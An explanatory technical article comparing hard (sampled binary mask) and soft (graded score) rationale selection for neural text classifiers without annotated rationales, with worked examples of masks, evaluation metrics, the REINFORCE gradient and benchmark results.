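# Hard and soft rationale selection in text classifiers, and the choice between them when no annotated rationales exist

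## Rationales, masks and what it means to have no annotations

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its millions of internal numbers. One remedy is to have the system point to the words that support its decision, which are called the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed that a rationale should be short enough for a person to take in and enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses the idea but calls it a highlight explanation, and studies it alongside free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning.

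Systems produce rationales in two ways. Under hard selection, one part of the system picks a subset of the words and another part classifies the text from that subset alone. Under soft selection, every word gets a graded score and the classifier may still use the whole text. Lei and colleagues trained their hard selector without any human-marked rationales, so lacking them doesn't make soft selection the obvious choice.

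### Hard masks, soft scores and the cut-off

Suppose the sentence "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" is labelled positive. A classifier first splits it into tokens, the units it reads. Many systems break rare words into pieces, but here each of the nine words counts as one token. A mask is a list of numbers, one per token, that set how much of each token to keep. Both rows below are masks for this sentence, with invented numbers.

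| | the | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft scores | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The hard mask keeps "acting is superb", so the predictor, the network that outputs the class, receives only those three tokens. The soft scores leave all nine tokens in place and rank them, with "thin" second.

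Soft scores become a rationale only once someone applies a cut-off, and the scores don't determine which one to use. A cut-off of 0.3 selects only "superb", while 0.15 selects "thin", "acting" and "superb". *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) tries two rules that fix the rationale's length instead. One keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, which for k = 3 are "thin", "acting" and "superb". The other keeps the run of k neighbouring tokens with the highest total, which is "acting is superb" (0.16 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.56). Although the scores and length are the same, only the first rationale includes "thin", the complaint about the plot.

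Binarisation is the step that turns graded numbers into a yes or no for each token. Besides a cut-off, a system can do it by sampling: the selector, the network that chooses or scores the tokens, gives each one a probability and then in effect tosses a weighted coin. What separates hard from soft selection is where this step falls. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, the selector gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 turns the scores into a mask, and the classifier works from the surviving paragraphs only. That is hard selection, although it starts from soft scores. Had the threshold come after the classification, to decide what to show a reader, it would have been soft selection with a tidier display. (As the court cases show, the unit need not be a word. *An Information Bottleneck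 Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) describes masks over sentences.)

Papers use conflicting names for the selector and predictor. Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call the selector the encoder and the predictor the decoder, as do Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) in *From outputs to insights*, a survey of the field. "Encoder" can therefore mean either component. Jain and colleagues use three networks: a support model that supplies scores, an extractor and a classifier. Newer papers use clearer names. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, has a "rationale selector" and a "classifier".

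### Three kinds of missing gold rationale

A gold rationale is one that a human annotator has marked. When several people annotate the same text, their marks have to be merged. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale chose it.

"No annotated rationales" can mean that they are missing from the training data, the tuning data, or the test data. Papers tend not to distinguish these cases. Mendez Guzman and colleagues call a method unsupervised if it gets no human rationales during training, but it may still use them in tuning or testing. The method also still learns from document labels, so "unsupervised" refers only to the rationales.

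Without gold rationales in training, the selector must learn from the document label alone. The nine-token sentence has 2⁹ = 512 possible hard masks. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average about 145 words, and a review of that length has roughly 4 × 10⁴³. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe searching through all combinations as computationally hard, and harder still when the underlying networks are weak.

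The label also stops guiding the selector before the rationale is complete. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) fed a trained predictor gold rationales in which they had replaced some tokens with random ones from the same review. On reviews of beer aroma, once more than about 60% of the tokens were genuine, adding more genuine ones did little to improve accuracy or reduce the training loss. In the example sentence, "superb" is probably enough to predict the label, so a selector that has found it gains little by also selecting "acting".

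Even a little annotation can help. *UNIREX* (2021) describes how to train when only some texts have gold rationales. Each batch includes a few of these texts, and the part of the training objective that rewards agreement with humans applies only to them.

A less obvious problem is the lack of gold rationales for tuning. Researchers usually choose how much text to keep, how strongly to reward unbroken phrases and when to stop training by trying several values and seeing which gives the best rationales on held-out data. Without gold rationales, they have no reference for judging which rationales are best. Much published work still uses annotations to make these choices. Jain and colleagues set the rationale length to the average length of the human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10%, where annotations existed, and to 20% of the text elsewhere. Liu and colleagues aimed for about 15% because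 the gold rationales in their datasets cover 10 to 20% of the text.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) reports that the annotated set was too small to split, so the researchers tried five values for each setting and reported the best test result among runs close to the target length. This may be a fair way to compare methods, but it overstates how well all of them would work for a user who has no annotations. Lei and colleagues were stricter and chose their stopping point without looking at annotations, and the experiments in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) kept the annotated reviews out of tuning altogether.

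A cut-off borrowed from the length of human rationales depends a good deal on who the annotators were and what instructions they had. DeYoung and colleagues found that gold rationales cover 9.35% of the text in the training set of a well-known film review dataset, but 19.1% in a validation subset where annotators had marked all the evidence. Jain and colleagues list 31% for film reviews from the same source.

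Without gold rationales for testing, researchers cannot measure how well the selected words agree with human choices. They can still measure classification accuracy, but a predictor can be accurate on a poor rationale. A cheaper substitute for gold rationales is to show people the selected words and ask them to guess the label. Jain and colleagues did this with 100 texts per dataset and three workers per rationale, and planned for about two minutes per item. Researchers can learn from this test whether a rationale is usable, but not what it left out.

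In most research on "unannotated" data, only the training set lacks gold rationales. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) uses three beer-review and three hotel-review datasets that have human rationales in the test sets but only class labels in the training sets. It notes that nearly all previous research in the field used the beer data. Methods that learn without gold rationales still need them for comparison, so the evidence about unannotated data comes from a few datasets with annotated test sets.

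Annotated rationales are scarce because marking them takes time, especially in long texts. DeYoung and colleagues paid two people to mark all the evidence in film reviews, which average 774 tokens, and each review took about 5 minutes. Full reports of medical trials average 4,761 tokens and require expertise, so they hired medical professionals, who took 31 minutes and cost $13 per document. At that rate, the 1,924 articles in the training portion would take about 1,000 hours and cost about $25,000. Each marked passage in a Wikipedia article took crowd workers 21 minutes, far longer than the researchers had planned when they set the pay at $1.50. However, DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier findings that, for some tasks, asking annotators to justify a label adds little effort. This helps only when the labels have yet to be collected, which is not the case for an existing set of star ratings.

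### Faithfulness, plausibility and their measures

A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Plausibility is how well it matches what humans would mark or accept, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to reach its decision. Suppose a classifier has learned to predict that a review is positive from the word "but". Highlighting "but" would be faithful, though readers would find it implausible. A rationale that highlighted "acting is superb" instead would be plausible but unfaithful.

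Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending because the explanation sounds right. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. On this view, gold rationales measure only plausibility, so someone without them loses the standard test of plausibility but can still test faithfulness.

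Three common measures compare a system's rationale with the gold rationale. For example, an annotator might mark "acting is superb" while the system selects "thin", "acting" and "superb".

Token F1 combines precision P (the share of selected tokens that are gold) with recall R (the share of gold tokens that the system selected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Two of the three selected tokens are among the three gold tokens, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3 (about 0.67).

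Overlap F1, usually called IOU F1, works on spans, meaning unbroken stretches of text. For a selected span A and a gold span B,

IOU = (tokens in both A and B) / (tokens in A or B)

and DeYoung and colleagues count a match when this exceeds 0.5. They then compute F1 over the matches. The selection "the acting is superb" shares three tokens with the gold span out of four in total, so IOU = 0.75, a match, and F1 is 1. The scattered selection consists of three one-word spans, none of which scores above 1/3, so its IOU F1 is 0 despite a token F1 of 0.67. Methods that pick isolated words fare badly on this measure for that reason alone.

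Soft scores need no cut-off for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It comes from lowering a threshold through the scores and recording precision at each level of recall:

AUPRC = sum of (gain in recall × precision at that point)

In the example, the gold tokens rank first, third and sixth, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 1/2. Each token adds 1/3 to recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72.

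Faithfulness calls for a different kind of test, in which the researcher changes the text and watches the model. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives, on the full text x, to the class it predicted. With rationale r,

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the whole sentence, 0.85 on "acting is superb" and 0.20 on "the plot is thin but the". Sufficiency is then 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85) and comprehensiveness 0.70 (0.90 − 0.20). A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Neither formula needs a gold rationale, but both need a definite set of words to remove, so soft scores again require a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest using the average length of human rationales, which still depends on annotation. Their alternative, called area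 over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. In a film review of average length, that means about 8 tokens at the first step and 387 at the last.

These two measures deserve some suspicion. Removing words can leave broken text such as "The plot is thin but the", and a drop in probability may reflect the model's trouble with such text as much as the loss of evidence. Sun lists this among the measures' limits and recommends treating them as particular diagnostic tests, alongside others. Sun also points to newer versions that normalise AOPC so that scores from different models become comparable. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that they could raise a model's scores on both measures dramatically without altering its predictions or its explanations on ordinary test texts,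 so a high score is weak evidence if somebody has optimised for it.

### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, brought most of these measures together. It also puts seven existing English datasets, each with document labels and gold rationales, into one format.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Training examples | Average tokens | Gold share of training text |
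|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 7,958 | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia text | 6,363 | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 24,029 | 303 | 17.4% |
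| CoS-E | which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 8,733 | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 549,309 | 16 | 27.3% |

The gold rationales are an imperfect standard. When DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with a reference rationale, usually the majority's, average token F1 ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.87 on FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. A system that scored 0.6 on BoolQ would agree with the majority about as well as a single annotator does.

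ERASER sorted its baseline models into "hard" and "soft". The hard group contained a version of the 2016 system by Lei and colleagues, which trains selector and predictor together, and pipelines that train the two separately on gold rationales. A pipeline's predictor works from the text its selector extracts only after training is over. The soft group used one classifier per dataset, a recurrent network that reads the whole text, with three ways of scoring the tokens. The first used the network's attention weights, the numbers it uses to blend information from different tokens. The second used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. The third was LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

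DeYoung and colleagues scored the hard and soft models on different metrics. They gave the hard models IOU F1 and token F1 but no faithfulness score, reasoning that a predictor which sees only the rationale must have used it. Jacovi and Goldberg would want that verified, because they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test like any other. The soft models were scored on AUPRC, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Classification performance is the only measure reported for both groups, so ERASER's own results cannot show which approach finds better rationales. The benchmark also assumes that gold rationales are available in training. Among its hard models, only one variant of the Lei system learned from document labels alone.

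## The case for hard selection: sampled binary masks

The best case for hard selection is still the system that Lei and colleagues published in 2016. Its predictor cannot use words that the selector leaves out, and the system needs no annotated rationales for training. In their tests, the selector picked the relevant part of the text more often than an attention model trained on the same kind of labels.

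### What a hard mask guarantees

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. A hard mask multiplies every embedding by 1 or 0, so a kept word passes through unchanged and a dropped word becomes a row of zeros. If the mask for "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" keeps only "acting is superb", the predictor receives three embeddings and six rows of zeros. Replacing "thin" with "dreadful" would not change the predictor's input or output, as long as the mask stayed the same.

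*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion". Jain and colleagues point out that it holds for a predictor of any complexity, because it depends only on the network's input. Dai and Goebel still rely on it in 2026. Their predictors are transformers, which are much larger and newer than the networks of 2016, but they also replace every unselected word with zeros.

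Soft scores don't provide such certainty. Suppose a classifier multiplies the evidence from each word by the word's score and adds up the results. In the earlier example, "plot" had a score of 0.10 and "superb" had 0.35. If the evidence is −8 for "plot" and +2 for "superb", "plot" contributes −0.8 and "superb" only +0.7. A reader who went by the scores would wrongly pick "superb" as the decisive word.

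The guarantee matters most when someone wants to rule a word out. Jain and colleagues give the example of a model that may be using a sensitive feature such as gender. If an auditor finds no gendered word in a hard-mask rationale, the predictor had none to work with, whereas with soft scores the auditor would know only that the gendered words scored low.

However, the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the full text, so changing "thin" to "dreadful" may change the mask and therefore the prediction. In the auditor's case, a gendered word could have led the selector to keep different words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their own hard system doesn't show why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor used it. In the worst case, the choice of words can itself signal the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes selectors that create a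 false link between the selected text and the label even in clean data.

The zeros cause a smaller leak. Dai and Goebel's predictor adds position information after the masking, so its input includes where each kept word stood in the review. This is unlikely to matter much for sentiment, but "only the selected words" is a slight overstatement.

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, also point out that the guarantee doesn't make a rationale plausible.

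### Training without marked rationales

Hard selection does not need gold rationales, although most of ERASER's hard models learned their yes-or-no masks from human annotations. An older line of research also gives human rationales to a classifier in training to make it more accurate, but Lei and colleagues distinguish their work from it.

Lei and colleagues designed their system to work without human rationales because they expected most practical applications to have none. The selector learns from how well the predictor does with the words it keeps. If the selector keeps "superb", the predictor can infer the label and the loss is low, so training makes that selection more likely. If it keeps "the but the", the predictor does badly and training makes that selection less likely.

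Later work kept this arrangement, including *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) and Dai and Goebel's basic system.

*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used a hard selector as a substitute for human annotation. The project needed rationales for a large number of reviews, and collecting them from people was too expensive, so the researchers trained a selector and predictor of the 2016 type and used the rationales it produced. For reviews of a beer's look, these averaged 21.4 words out of 125.4.

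### From probabilities to a mask

The selector in the 2016 system is a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions and gives each word a probability of being selected. The system then uses that probability to sample a yes-or-no value, called a Bernoulli variable, for each word.

Lei and colleagues tried two ways of making the draws. Write x for the text, z for the whole mask and z₁, z₂ and so on for its entries. Under independent selection, the probability of a mask is a simple product:

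p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(zₙ | x)

The probabilities still reflect context, since the network has read the whole text before it assigns them. But the draw for one word takes no account of how the draws for its neighbours came out. Dependent selection removes that restriction by letting each probability depend on the earlier draws:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

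For example, suppose that each word of "acting is superb" has an even chance of selection. With independent draws, the system keeps all three words one time in eight, drops all three one time in eight, and splits the phrase the other 75% of the time. Now suppose that each draw after the first has a 90% chance of matching the one before it. Every word still has an even chance overall, but the phrase is kept or dropped whole 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The dependent version needs an extra recurrent layer to keep track of earlier choices. Lei and colleagues made this layer small, so the two selectors had similar sizes (323,000 and 358,000 parameters).

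The predictor then makes its prediction from the kept words. In the beer experiments, it was a recurrent network of the same type as the selector, with its own parameters. It predicted a rating between 0 and 1, which is a regression task, and its loss was the squared difference from the reviewer's rating. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy instead, which grows as the predicted probability of the correct class falls. Dai and Goebel use this loss, and the rest of the method works the same way.

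### Paying for length and for broken phrases

Left to itself, the selector has an easy way to help the predictor: keep everything. As Bastings and colleagues observe, nothing in the setup so far prevents this, and the result would be a standard text classifier with no rationale at all. Lei and colleagues therefore added two penalties:

cost(z) = prediction loss + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

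The constant λ₁ weights the penalty on the number of words kept, and λ₂ weights the penalty on switches between dropped and kept words. In the example sentence, the three-word rationale "acting is superb" involves one switch, from dropped to kept at "acting", because the phrase runs to the end of the sentence. Keeping "thin", "acting" and "superb" as separate words involves five. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. At λ₁ = 0.0003, the total penalty is 0.0015 for the phrase (3 × 0.0003 + 1 × 0.0006) and 0.0039 for the separate words (3 × 0.0003 + 5 × 0.0006).

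These amounts are small, but they are not negligible next to the prediction loss. The best network that Lei and colleagues trained on full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to being off by a little under half a star. A rationale of 19 words, about 13% of an average review, adds 0.0057 to the loss for its length alone. The selector therefore has to weigh the penalty for including a word against how much the word improves the prediction.

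A fixed penalty per word makes the final length hard to predict, so the researcher has to try several values to get the length they want. Later systems set a target length instead. Jain and colleagues apply no penalty until the rationale exceeds the target, while Dai and Goebel penalise the squared distance from it in either direction. For a nine-word text and a target of three words, a one-word rationale has a penalty of 0 under Jain and colleagues' rule and (1 − 3)² = 4 under Dai and Goebel's, before weighting. Dai and Goebel's rule therefore pushes the selector to add words after it has selected "superb", and the other two do not. None of these penalties requires a gold rationale, but someone still has to choose the target.

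### The expected cost

Because the mask is random, the same text can produce a low cost on one draw and a high cost on the next. Training minimises the average over all possible masks, each weighted by its probability:

expected cost = Σ p(z | x) × cost(z), summed over every mask z

Training averages the losses after the predictor has made its predictions, so each sampled rationale has to support the prediction by itself, and a good rationale can't compensate for a useless one. Suppose a classifier's selector switches between two masks equally often. With one mask the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and with the other 0.1. Averaging the two probabilities first would give 0.5, and a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The expected loss instead averages the two losses, 0.11 and 2.30, which gives 1.20. Bastings and colleagues bring out this effect of averaging losses by restating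 the model in terms of probability, where the training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct label.

The sum is also the main obstacle, because it has one term for every possible mask, far too many to compute for a review of ordinary length. Lei and colleagues didn't want to restrict the networks to make the sum tractable, so they assumed only that they could sample from the selector.

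### The REINFORCE gradient, line by line

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Sampling a mask does not complicate this for the predictor. One draws a mask, computes the loss and updates the predictor's parameters as usual, as if the kept words were the whole text.

The selector is harder to train because its mask is sampled. Changing a probability from 0.60 to 0.61 almost never changes the sampled mask, so the mask has no useful slope. (Later researchers replaced the draws with smoother ones that do have a slope.) REINFORCE avoids this problem by using the slope of the mask's probability instead. Below, θ is a parameter of the selector and ∂/∂θ is the rate of change with respect to it.

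The derivation starts from the gradient of the expected cost:

∂/∂θ Σ p(z | x) × cost(z)

For a given mask, the cost doesn't depend on θ. The selector affects the cost only by making some masks more likely than others. The derivative therefore applies to the probability alone:

= Σ cost(z) × ∂p(z | x)/∂θ

This is still a sum over every mask, and it isn't an average, since the terms no longer carry the weights p(z | x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(z | x) puts the weights back without changing the value:

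= Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) × [∂p(z | x)/∂θ] / p(z | x)

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity, so the last factor is the derivative of log p(z | x):

= Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ

The sum is now an average over masks, weighted by how often the selector produces them:

= E[ cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ ]

where E stands for the average over masks drawn from the selector. An average is something one can estimate from samples. The system draws a few masks, computes the product in brackets for each, and takes the mean. Lei and colleagues call the result a doubly stochastic gradient, since chance enters both in which texts make up a training batch and in which masks the selector draws for them.

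When words are selected independently, the derivative of the sampled mask's log-probability with respect to a word's selection probability p is 1/p if the word is kept and −1/(1 − p) if it is dropped.

### A worked example with two words

Suppose the selector chooses from only two words, "superb" and "thin", and the label is positive. It keeps "superb" with probability 0.6 and "thin" with probability 0.5, independently. The costs below are invented, but their order makes sense because "superb" alone is a short and sufficient rationale, while "thin" alone misleads the predictor. The last column gives the REINFORCE estimate of the gradient with respect to the probability of "superb" when that mask is the only sample.

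| Words kept | Probability | Cost | Derivative of the log | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" only | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | +0.33 |
| "thin" only | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 1.5 | −1/0.4 = −2.50 | −3.75 |
| both | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | +1.00 |
| neither | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.9 | −1/0.4 = −2.50 | −2.25 |

The expected cost is 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.72.

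With only four masks, one can compute the true gradient directly. The loss averages 0.4 when the system keeps "superb" (halfway between 0.2 and 0.6) and 1.2 when it drops the word (halfway between 1.5 and 0.9). The gradient for "superb" is the difference, 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so raising the probability of keeping the word lowers the expected loss. The same calculation for "thin" gives +0.48, so lowering its probability reduces the expected loss. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 would move the probabilities to 0.68 for "superb" and about 0.45 for "thin", reducing the expected loss from 0.72 to 0.63.

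The REINFORCE estimates are right on average: 0.30 × 0.33 + 0.20 × (−3.75) + 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.20 × (−2.25) = −0.8. But no single estimate is close to −0.8. They range from −3.75 to +1.0, and they have the wrong sign whenever the system keeps "superb", which is 60% of the time. In those cases the update makes the system less likely to keep "superb", even when it has drawn the best of the four masks.

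The reason is that every cost in the table is positive. REINFORCE lowers the probability of each mask it samples in proportion to that mask's cost, so good masks end up more probable than bad ones only because the bad ones are lowered more. Learning therefore depends on many draws. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 1.88, more than twice the size of the gradient, and averaging 100 draws would still leave it at 0.19.

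Lei and colleagues suggested variance reduction as a possible improvement. A common form subtracts a typical cost before multiplying, so that a mask counts as good or bad relative to the average. Subtracting 0.72 in the example turns the four estimates into −0.87, −1.95, −0.20 and −0.45, in the order of the table. Their weighted average is still −0.8, but all four now have the right sign, and the standard deviation falls to 0.63. (In practice nobody knows the expected cost exactly, and a running average of recent costs takes its place.)

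The problem is worse in a real review, because a mask over 145 words produces a single loss. REINFORCE multiplies every word's term by that loss, so a filler word that happened to be in a good mask gets the same credit as "superb", and only repeated sampling can distinguish the two. Jain and colleagues attribute the method's high variance to this large space of possible rationales, and later users found joint training difficult on other datasets.

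### The beer-review test

To find out whether such a noisy procedure can learn anything, Lei and colleagues tested it on about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Reviewers describe a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste, and rate each aspect and the beer overall from 0 to 5 stars. The ratings were the only supervision. For testing, the researchers had 994 reviews with each sentence labeled for the aspect or aspects it discusses.

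People who like how a beer looks tend to like how it smells, and the ratings for any two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. A selector could therefore have predicted the appearance rating quite well from words about smell, which would have spoiled the experiment. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted each aspect's rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% after this step.

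The soft method used for comparison was an attention model, also built on bidirectional recurrent networks. It gave every word a weight, averaged the network's internal states using those weights, and predicted the rating from the average. The researchers took its highest-weighted words as the rationale, matching the number of words their own selector kept. A third system, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) using single words and word pairs, picked the words with the highest feature weights.

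The measure was precision, here the percentage of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect. The figures in brackets are the percentages of the text selected. The last row comes from Bastings and colleagues, who rebuilt the hard system in 2019.

| System | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selector, dependent draws | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |
| Hard selector, independent draws | 94.8 (13) | 93.8 (7) | 79.3 (7) |
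| Attention | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
| Support vector machine | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
| Hard selector, rebuilt by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 (13) | 95.1 (7) | 80.5 (7) |

The dependent selector beat attention by 15.7 points on appearance, 6.7 on smell and 14.9 on palate. For appearance, 19.4% of the words attention selected came from the wrong part of the review, compared with 3.7% for the selector. Dependent draws added only 0.9 to 1.5 points over independent ones, although Lei and colleagues report that they generally sped up learning. Both versions chose poor rationales in the first few passes through the data, but their precision then climbed, so the noise in the gradient didn't prevent learning here.

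This is evidence against soft selection when no annotated rationales exist, a setting where it might seem the natural choice. Neither system learned from rationale labels, and the two selected almost equal amounts of text. Lei and colleagues also chose their stopping point without annotations, so the hard selector's lead didn't depend on labels that a real user would lack.

The comparison comes from one experiment in 2016, though, and wasn't entirely even. The hard selector was penalised for broken phrases, and Lei and colleagues describe no such penalty for the attention model. Favouring neighbouring words helps because the test labels cover whole sentences, so the word next to a correct one is probably correct too. Some of the gap may therefore come from the phrase penalty rather than hard masking. The attention weights also apply to internal states that mix information from surrounding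 words, so a high weight at one position may reflect a word somewhere else.

The measure is lenient in another way, because a selector gets full marks for choosing only "a", "of" and "the" from the sentence about appearance. High precision shows that the system found the right topic, but not that it found the words that justify the rating. Precision also doesn't measure how much of the relevant text the system missed.

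Bastings and colleagues reproduced only the hard-selection figures. Their rebuilt selector came within 1.5 points of the original on every aspect. They copied the attention figures from the 2016 paper, so those still come from a single implementation.

The scores also depend on the setup. When Liu and colleagues ran the same basic framework on beer reviews in 2025, with smoother sampling in place of REINFORCE and about 15% of the text selected, precision was 75.0 for appearance and 67.0 for aroma. Token F1 was 66.5 for appearance and 65.8 for aroma, with a standard deviation of 10.4 across five runs for aroma. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2016, but they are a reason not to expect 95% precision from a hard selector on new data.

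### A test with no gold rationales at all

Lei and colleagues also ran an experiment that used no annotated rationales, even for testing. The task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one on AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. The training data consisted of 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar. The researchers reasoned that a good rationale should preserve what a question is about, so they judged the selected words by how well a system could use them to retrieve similar questions. They measured retrieval with mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the list.

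On the test questions, the full body text scored 53.0. A dependent selector that kept 11.6% of the words scored 54.6, and one that kept 32.8% scored 55.6. Dropping most of the text improved retrieval slightly, presumably because the descriptions contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Some of the selected fragments were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help identify a problem.

However, the question titles alone scored 60.0 with about 10% of the words. The selector could choose words from the title as well as the body, which gave it an advantage over the body-only baseline, but it still scored lower than the titles alone. Lei and colleagues did not include an attention model in this test, so it supports the claim that a hard selector can learn without annotations, but not that it learns better than a soft one.

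## The case for soft selection: graded scores over the whole text

The hard selector of 2016 learned from document labels alone, but its randomly sampled masks made the training signal noisy. Soft selection avoids this noise because training can adjust the scores of all the words at once. This is a good reason to use it on short texts when no annotated rationales exist. The argument is weaker for long texts, and most of the supporting experiments used annotations at some point.

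### Where soft scores come from

Attention is the most common source. The classifier turns each word into a list of numbers hᵢ that reflects the word and its context, and a small extra layer turns hᵢ into a single raw value eᵢ. An exponential function then converts the raw values into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

The classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average c = Σ aᵢhᵢ. Nobody has to mark the important words, because weights that favour them give a more useful average and so a lower loss.

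Transformers have many layers of attention, each with several "heads" that compute their own weights, so researchers must choose which weights to use. Jain and colleagues use BERT, a widely used transformer, and take the attention weights from its classification token to the other tokens in the second-to-last layer. They average these weights over the heads and, when a word is split into pieces, add up the weights of its pieces. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) average the attention that each token receives within one head. They picked the head that ranked the words best on annotated data, which a user without annotations could not do.

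Input gradients work with any trained network, with or without an attention layer. They measure how much a small change in a word's embedding changes the loss. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) compute the loss as if the label were negative, whatever the true label, and score each word by the size of its gradient. A large gradient marks a word whose embedding would have to change a lot to make the prediction negative.

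LIME fits its simple model to predictions on texts with random words hidden, so it needs no access to the network's internal numbers. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a text with both "superb" and "acting", 0.90 with only "superb", 0.60 with only "acting" and 0.50 with neither. A linear fit to these four results gives "superb" a score of 0.375 and "acting" a score of 0.075. Real texts need many more versions. Bujel and colleagues used 5,000 per sentence, and they cite an earlier finding that LIME was 1,000 times slower than attention.

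The last source is a score that the network learns specifically so that people can read it. Rei and Søgaard point out that the exponential in ordinary attention tends to favour a single word, although a text may contain several relevant words or none. They replaced it with a sigmoid function, which maps each raw value to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−eᵢ)),  aᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sₖ

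The classifier uses the normalised weights aᵢ, while sᵢ serves as the word's score, with 0.5 as a natural cut-off.

On five of the ERASER datasets, DeYoung and colleagues found these areas under the precision-recall curve for attention, gradients and LIME:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
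| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention did best on film reviews and LIME did best on e-SNLI, while attention and gradients both did worse than random scores on FEVER. Someone without annotated rationales would therefore struggle to know which scoring method to trust on a new dataset.

### Weighted soft attention, worked through

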